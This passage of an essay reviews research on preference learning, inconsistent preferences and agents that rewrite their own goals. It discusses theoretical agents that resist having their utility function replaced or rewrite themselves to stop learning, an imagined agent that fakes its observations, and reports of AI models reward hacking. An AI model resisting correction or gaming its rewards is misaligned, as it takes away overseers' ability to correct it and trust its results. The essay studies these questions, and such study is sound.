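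Uncertainty can help as well. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses people who choose between two options without knowing which is right, like a doctor deciding whether a patient is ill. Her decisions in doubtful cases reveal how she weighs a false alarm against a missed case, and can do so even if she is not a perfect decision-maker. Her decisions reveal nothing about this when she is certain of the diagnosis.

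None of these methods determines which influences on a choice count as mistakes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that economists who correct preferences for bias or addiction have to base that judgment on something other than the preferences. An assistant may be able to avoid the question if its only job is to choose as its user would. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, an AI agent that saw 13 of a person's choices between lotteries correctly predicted 74% of her later ones, compared with 71% for an agent that had her written instructions. Seeing two choices was enough to match the accuracy of having the instructions. The advantage of seeing choices was largest for people who often broke the independence rule. But if they would have corrected those choices on reflection, the agent was learning to repeat their mistakes.

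### Which part of a person to serve

An assistant that knows everything about its user, including that her wishes conflict, still has to decide which of them to act on. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023) describe a person as parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, plus some process that turns what the parts want into actions. They object that most plans for making AI do what people want leave out the conflict between these parts.

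One policy is to give people whatever they request or click on. If someone asks for help to be more productive at work, an assistant following this policy could make her stop caring about her friends, family and hobbies. That would satisfy her request but not most of the other things she wanted when she made it.

Recommendation systems that learn from clicks follow a version of this policy. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a user who wants calm music while she works but listens longer when the app plays distracting songs. She can teach the app to offer calm music, but only by resisting the temptation she wanted help with. Suppose distracting songs keep her listening for 30 minutes and calm ones for 10, and the app maximises listening time. Even if she always accepts calm music, she has to refuse the distracting songs more than two-thirds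 of the time before the app gets more listening time by offering calm ones.

Another policy is to serve the person's parts directly and find a better compromise between them than the person would. In Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar's example, someone asks for a nice place to go on holiday with her partner. The assistant simulates years of her thinking, concludes that she wants to leave him, and books somewhere horrible to provoke an argument. It may be right about what she would conclude on reflection, but it didn't do what she asked.

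A third approach is to model the whole person, conflicts included, and make every part of the model more capable. Some of the person's values may be harder to compute than others, and nobody knows which would gain influence as the model improved. Bargaining between the parts has a similar weakness. A theorem by Andrew Critch implies that an efficient compromise between parties with different beliefs gives more and more weight to whichever party predicts events better. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar call this "somewhat cruel", since a part of someone could lose influence because it forecasts badly.

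They also doubt that appealing to preferences about preferences would settle the matter, because those can conflict too and may have several stable solutions. In the comments, Charlie Steiner replies that several solutions are fine as long as people trust the reasoning that leads to them. Kulveit answers that the number of solutions was not the main worry. He would trust people who deliberated for a thousand years, but not a series of language models that each decided how to train the next.

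The commenter avturchin would give up on learning values and tell AI to follow instructions and do no damage. Matthew_Opitz objects that people disagree about what counts as damage, such as whether some kinds of surgery harm or improve the body. Kulveit adds that almost every action risks some damage, so a strict reading of the rule might forbid them all. baturinsky thinks that arguing about values is part of being human, and that AI should leave such decisions to people whenever it can.

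That last suggestion seems the best for everyday assistants, but it doesn't entirely avoid the problem. If an assistant asks the woman with the two flat reservations which flat she wants, her answer will depend on the day. The assistant can safely tell her what her swaps have cost, but it can't choose a flat for her without favouring one day's preference over another's.

### Observations that separate the two errors

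An assistant that can ask questions and offer choices can tell a mistaken self-model from inconsistent preferences in several ways. It should first make sure Beth knows the relevant facts about her options. If she changes her route when she learns that the noodle shop is closed, she only had a false belief about the world.

| Test | She is wrong about what she wants | Her preferences are inconsistent |
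|---|---|---|
| Offer the same choice on different days and in different words | She chooses the same way each time. | Her choice changes with the day or the wording. |
| Ask how satisfied she expects to be, then ask again afterwards | Her forecasts keep missing in the same direction. | Her forecasts may be right, but her ranking of the options depends on when she is asked. |
| Show her what she has chosen in the rest of her life | She changes her plan and sticks to the new one. | She may plan better, but the conflict remains. |
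| Let her try both options | She settles on the one she had underrated. | She goes on switching. |

The assistant should repeat each test, because one changed answer may be a slip. Someone who makes both errors will show signs of both, and asking about her future choices can reveal this. Alice and Beth both have inconsistent preferences, but only Alice is mistaken about hers. If the assistant asks Alice at the start where she will eat, she will wrongly say the café. If it asks Beth where she would eat if she took the short route, she will correctly say the doughnut shop.

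As with the party-going student, a correct prediction does not rule out a mistaken self-model. The flat-hunter could predict that she would sign for the larger flat, so the assistant would need to compare her stated reasons with her past choices in other settings. It makes sense to do this before she tries both flats, since living in one might change what she wants.

A new offer can separate the two gym members who behaved identically. Suppose the gym sells a slightly cheaper membership that requires them to exercise. The woman who means to exercise expects to go anyway, so she takes the discount. The woman who likes being a member values the new contract at 1 − 1.5/2 + 1/3 = 0.58 and the old one at 1, so she refuses unless the discount is worth more than 0.42 to her.

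## Agents that change their own preferences

The gym member who stays at home can change her contract, but she can't delete her reluctance to exercise. A computer program that can rewrite the code or numbers behind its preferences might be able to do something like that. If such an agent corrects one of the two errors, a mistaken self-model or inconsistent preferences, it can make the other permanent.

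Suppose the woman looking for a flat could easily edit the weights she gives to size and commute. On Sundays she gives size 0.7 and commute 0.3, and for the rest of the week she reverses them, so she keeps paying to swap her reservation. She believes the Sunday weights are her real ones, so she deletes the others. Flat A now scores 7.2 and Flat B 5.9 every day. She moves into A and never pays for another swap.

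Her preferences are now consistent, and her self-model is accurate because she has changed her preferences to fit it. She makes the same choice every day, and the weights she reports predict it. If someone asks her after a long commute home whether she regrets taking A, she says no, because the commute counts for only 0.3. Yet by the weights she used to have on six days out of seven, she has given up a flat worth 7.1 for one worth 4.8. If she had used the wrong spreadsheet without changing her preferences, she would have taken the same flat, but she might have come to hate the commute and moved out.

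The edit did no harm according to her new preferences. A more informative test is whether she would have made it if she had known her preferences at the time. On a Monday, she would have refused if she had seen the correct weights, because the edit would commit her to the worse flat.

### Which agents keep their goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent agents will try to preserve their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's later versions also pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this holds. In its model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that sets either the utility function or the rule for choosing actions that the agent will use at the next step.

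Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
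- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its modified self will act.

Suppose the program wins 60% of its games, a win is worth 1, and each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so continuing to play is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. With the new utility function, the program would have no reason to play well and would win perhaps 10% of its games.

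| | Value of keeping the utility function | Value of replacing it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent can't do better than a permanent score of 1. In the worst case, once it had that score, it would care only about surviving to keep it. The ignorant agent has no reason to damage itself or to avoid doing so, so it may damage itself by accident. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) extends this distinction to changes that an agent's surroundings help to cause, such as damage to its internals.

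Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes. It may rewrite its code to run faster, for example, but its later versions will do as well under the original utility function as if it had changed nothing. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement. The newer proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

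To keep its goals, an agent must foresee how a change will affect its behaviour and know that it should judge the result by its present utility function. The proof also assumes that the agent can apply that function correctly. The woman with the flats foresaw that she would choose A and tried to judge this by her present preferences, but she relied on a wrong description of them. The agent in the model can't make this mistake, because it decides with the utility function itself.

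Realistic agents also resist attempts to replace their utility function, even if their designers gave them the wrong one. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. If someone offered the woman her old weights back, she would refuse, because she would calculate that they would lead her to a flat worth 5.9 instead of 7.2.

### How small errors grow

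These results assume an agent that always picks the best option. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that may make imperfect choices, have a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too heavily. Of these flaws, only imperfect choices can lead to losses that grow over time.

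The growth comes from discounting. Suppose again that each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so an agent can gain at most 10. Suppose also that its choices can lose it up to 0.1, measured at the start. A loss 20 steps later counts for only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, of its size. The agent might therefore turn itself into a version that will lose 0.82 by then, because that counts as a loss of only 0.1 at the start. In general, an error of ε at the start can become a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) at step t, where γ is the discount factor, up to the most the agent can lose.

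An agent that chooses perfectly but has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. If ε is 0.005 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the most it can lose is 0.1.

| Steps after the start | Largest loss from imperfect choices | Largest loss from a slightly wrong utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
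| 40 | 6.77 | 0.10 |
| 44 or more | 10.00 | 0.10 |

The agent accepts only changes that look good by its slightly wrong utility function, so the loss in the last column stays the same and the agent never corrects the error. The edited flat-hunter is in the same position, although her error is large. Her choices in ten years will be no worse than they are now, but she has no reason to improve them.

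The figures for imperfect choices are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself however it likes and that nobody can correct it. They don't predict that every such agent would deteriorate this badly. Whether the agent acts against its own interests is also debatable. If it really cares so little about later steps, it has lost only 0.1 by its own measure. But designers may use discounting only to make calculations manageable while caring about the long run themselves, in which case the later losses matter in full.

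Knowing about the problem might not help such an agent much, because it would think about its own imperfection with the same imperfect reasoning.

### Whether inconsistency can protect an agent

The flat-hunter's only warning was that she changed her mind every Monday, and her edit removed that warning. In a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, a writer proposes that inconsistent preferences may protect agents more generally. The writer developed the idea at MATS, a research training programme, mentored by Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who formerly worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

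*Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* points out that an agent can only tell whether it has reached a goal by its own internal signs. Clippy, an imaginary machine that wants as many paperclips as possible, could connect its sensors to a simulator and watch simulated paperclips pile up forever. People do similar things. *Evaluation avoidance* describes someone who feels bad when he reflects on his life, and binges on videos to avoid reflecting. The problem remains, but he has stopped the reflection that would make him notice it.

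One possible answer is that evolution gave animals goals that are hard to fake. According to the post, this is incomplete because people are often unsure what they want. The post suggests that this uncertainty is useful. In its example, Alice wants to be successful. A rejection would make her feel less successful, so she is inclined to apply only to a mediocre university that is certain to take her. But she also wants her friend to think she is successful, and the friend would think less of her for not trying. Guilt about this leads her to apply to a prestigious university, and she ends up more successful than if she had avoided the risk of rejection.

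In the post's model, Alice acts on one goal at a time, which she picks at random, weighted by how strongly she identifies with each. This makes her choices inconsistent, but it hedges against the chance that her favourite goal is a bad guide.

The example works without the inconsistency, though. Suppose the prestigious application scores 1 for Alice's own feelings and 6 for her friend's opinion, and the safe one scores 4 and 2. If Alice adds the scores, the prestigious application wins by 7 to 6, and she always chooses it. If she tosses a coin to decide which goal to follow, she makes the safe application half the time. So the protection comes from having two measures of success that fail in different ways, and she can combine them into one consistent ranking. A commenter raised a similar doubt, asking whether two utility functions would have to become one.

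Competing goals can also create new ways to cheat. In a footnote, the writer imagines an agent that splits a calculation between two parts and hopes for a high answer. One part could win the agent's favour by exaggerating its result, until the agent replaces the other part with a copy of the exaggerating one. The writer presents the whole proposal as tentative and hopes to turn it into a formal or empirical model.

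Several commenters on *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* offered other explanations. One thought that people often cheat themselves, and that when they don't, it is because they care about the real thing. The writer agreed that self-deception is the default, but said the puzzle was why people don't deceive themselves so much that they die. The commenter replied that people value keeping their inner measures close to what they are supposed to measure.

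That explanation seems simpler, and it fits the realistic agents fairly well. An agent that wants real paperclips has no reason to change that goal. But Everitt and colleagues' proof doesn't cover Clippy's trick, in which Clippy leaves its utility function alone and falsifies its observations. They note that their chess program might still tamper with the board. To resist that, an agent needs a utility function that depends on the state of the world and not just on its observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* concludes that such agents would not edit their goals to fool themselves.

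Another commenter suggested that unpredictable people are harder to exploit. Being unpredictable does help in rock-paper-scissors, but a player with perfectly consistent preferences can also choose moves at random. The woman with the reservations would be no safer if a coin toss decided which weights she had each morning, because she would still pay whenever she changed her mind.

The proposal is more convincing for agents that can rewrite themselves, because a conflict may be the only sign that their self-model is wrong. Even then, the agent doesn't have to act on the conflict. The woman could have saved 1,000 euros in fees by keeping her reservation for B and writing down each day which flat she preferred. After ten weeks she would have known that she wanted B on six days out of seven.

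If an agent resolves conflicts between its preferences by editing them, the outcome may depend on how far into the future each preference extends. One commenter on the series described someone who wakes up with a hangover and so has a reason to get rid of her wish to drink. She had little reason to protect that wish the evening before, since she cared only about that evening. Over time, such edits would favour long-term preferences, whether or not they were better.

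### Consistent but stuck

Agents with consistent preferences can also choose badly. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a later post from the same programme, describes agents that have one stable utility function but don't trust their later selves. Dean, for example, would do more work if he went to bed early, but he stays up because he doesn't believe he would use the morning well.

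Suppose an agent can choose 0, 1 or 2 units of reward each day, and discounts each day by 0.9. It has always chosen 1, and it expects that if it ever chose anything else, it would choose 0 for ever after. Continuing is worth 10, and taking 2 today is worth only 2, so it continues. Choosing 2 every day would be worth 20. Its prediction may be quite correct, but it never finds out. (The weak point, which the post acknowledges, is that an agent that did take the 2 would have no good reason to carry out its threat.)

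Here, the agent would benefit from adopting a self-model that isn't yet true. If it came to believe it would choose 2 every day, choosing 2 today would be its best option, and the belief would become true. The post suggests that people use identities this way. A recovering alcoholic who thinks of herself as sober doesn't recalculate the value of her record each time someone offers her a drink. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) extends this work to games with several players and stages.

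### Learning about one's own values

The flat-hunter treated a guess about her weights as settled. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write on LessWrong, argue that people make such guesses constantly. On their view, the brain treats feelings of reward as evidence about what people call their values, much as it treats sights as evidence about the outside world. This evidence can be misleading. For example, someone who feels disgust at escamoles, a dish of ant larvae and pupae, may attribute the feeling to an automatic aversion to insects and conclude that it is poor evidence about her values.

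An agent that thinks this way has a reason to wait before it edits itself. Suppose the woman is 80% sure that her weights are 0.7 for size and 0.3 for commute, and 20% sure that they are the reverse. Choosing A now is worth 0.8 × 7.2 + 0.2 × 4.8 = 6.72, and B is worth 6.14. If she first finds out which weights are right, she can expect 0.8 × 7.2 + 0.2 × 7.1 = 7.18, so she should be willing to give up to 0.46 to find out. Once she has made 0.7 and 0.3 her goal, she would no longer give up anything to find out.

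This calculation assumes that there are right weights to find. One critic objects that someone who tries a thing and is disappointed has learned about the thing, not about her values. In the critic's view, a teenager who outgrows an ideal has changed rather than discovered what she valued all along. The other side replies that the theory describes how brains model themselves and doesn't guarantee that anything real matches the model. They compare values to a computer-generated apple on a television. There is no apple, but viewers can still predict where its spots will be, and if half the screen turns blue, they conclude that the television has a fault.

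Another critic answers that without a real apple to compare it with, nobody can tell whether the blue half is a mistake or part of the picture. Similarly, a woman who finds singing meaningless while she is ill could decide that the illness is distorting her feelings or that she values singing only when she is well, and everything she feels is consistent with both explanations.

This is a serious objection to the idea that reflection must lead to one answer, and it is also a reason for an agent to avoid irreversible edits to its preferences. The flat-hunter treated her weekday weights as a fault, but she could have reconsidered if she had kept a copy of them.

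### Language models that train other models

All of this work is theoretical. The results on self-modification are theorems about idealised agents, and the MATS page *Richard Ngo* describes the work in Ngo's group as "highly abstract, philosophical and exploratory". The post on self-distrust states that its examples are human and that its connection to AI needs more work.

Language models are getting better at changing how a model behaves, a skill that such an agent would need. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) reports results on PostTrainBench, which tests how much AI agents can improve an openly available model by training it further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, and Locus, a system that runs on Claude Opus 5, has now scored 44.7%. The test measures how capable the trained models become, so it doesn't show whether an agent would pass on its own preferences.

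There is also evidence that AI models game their goals, although people set those goals for them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. This cheating resembles Clippy's simulator more than the flat-hunter's edit.

Mahajan and colleagues ran the experiment closest to her edit. They instructed models to follow their own stated rankings of values, which often moved the models' choices further from those rankings. But an instruction is much weaker than a change to the model itself, such as when Blandfort and Pawar altered a model's behaviour by training it.

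A more direct test could use the Qwen3 model from partway through its training, when it chose according to its planted weights but described them poorly. Researchers could train a copy to choose by the weights that the original reported. If the training worked, the copy would choose consistently and describe itself correctly, but it would have lost most of the original's preferences. Someone who tested only the copy couldn't detect that loss without a record of the planted weights.
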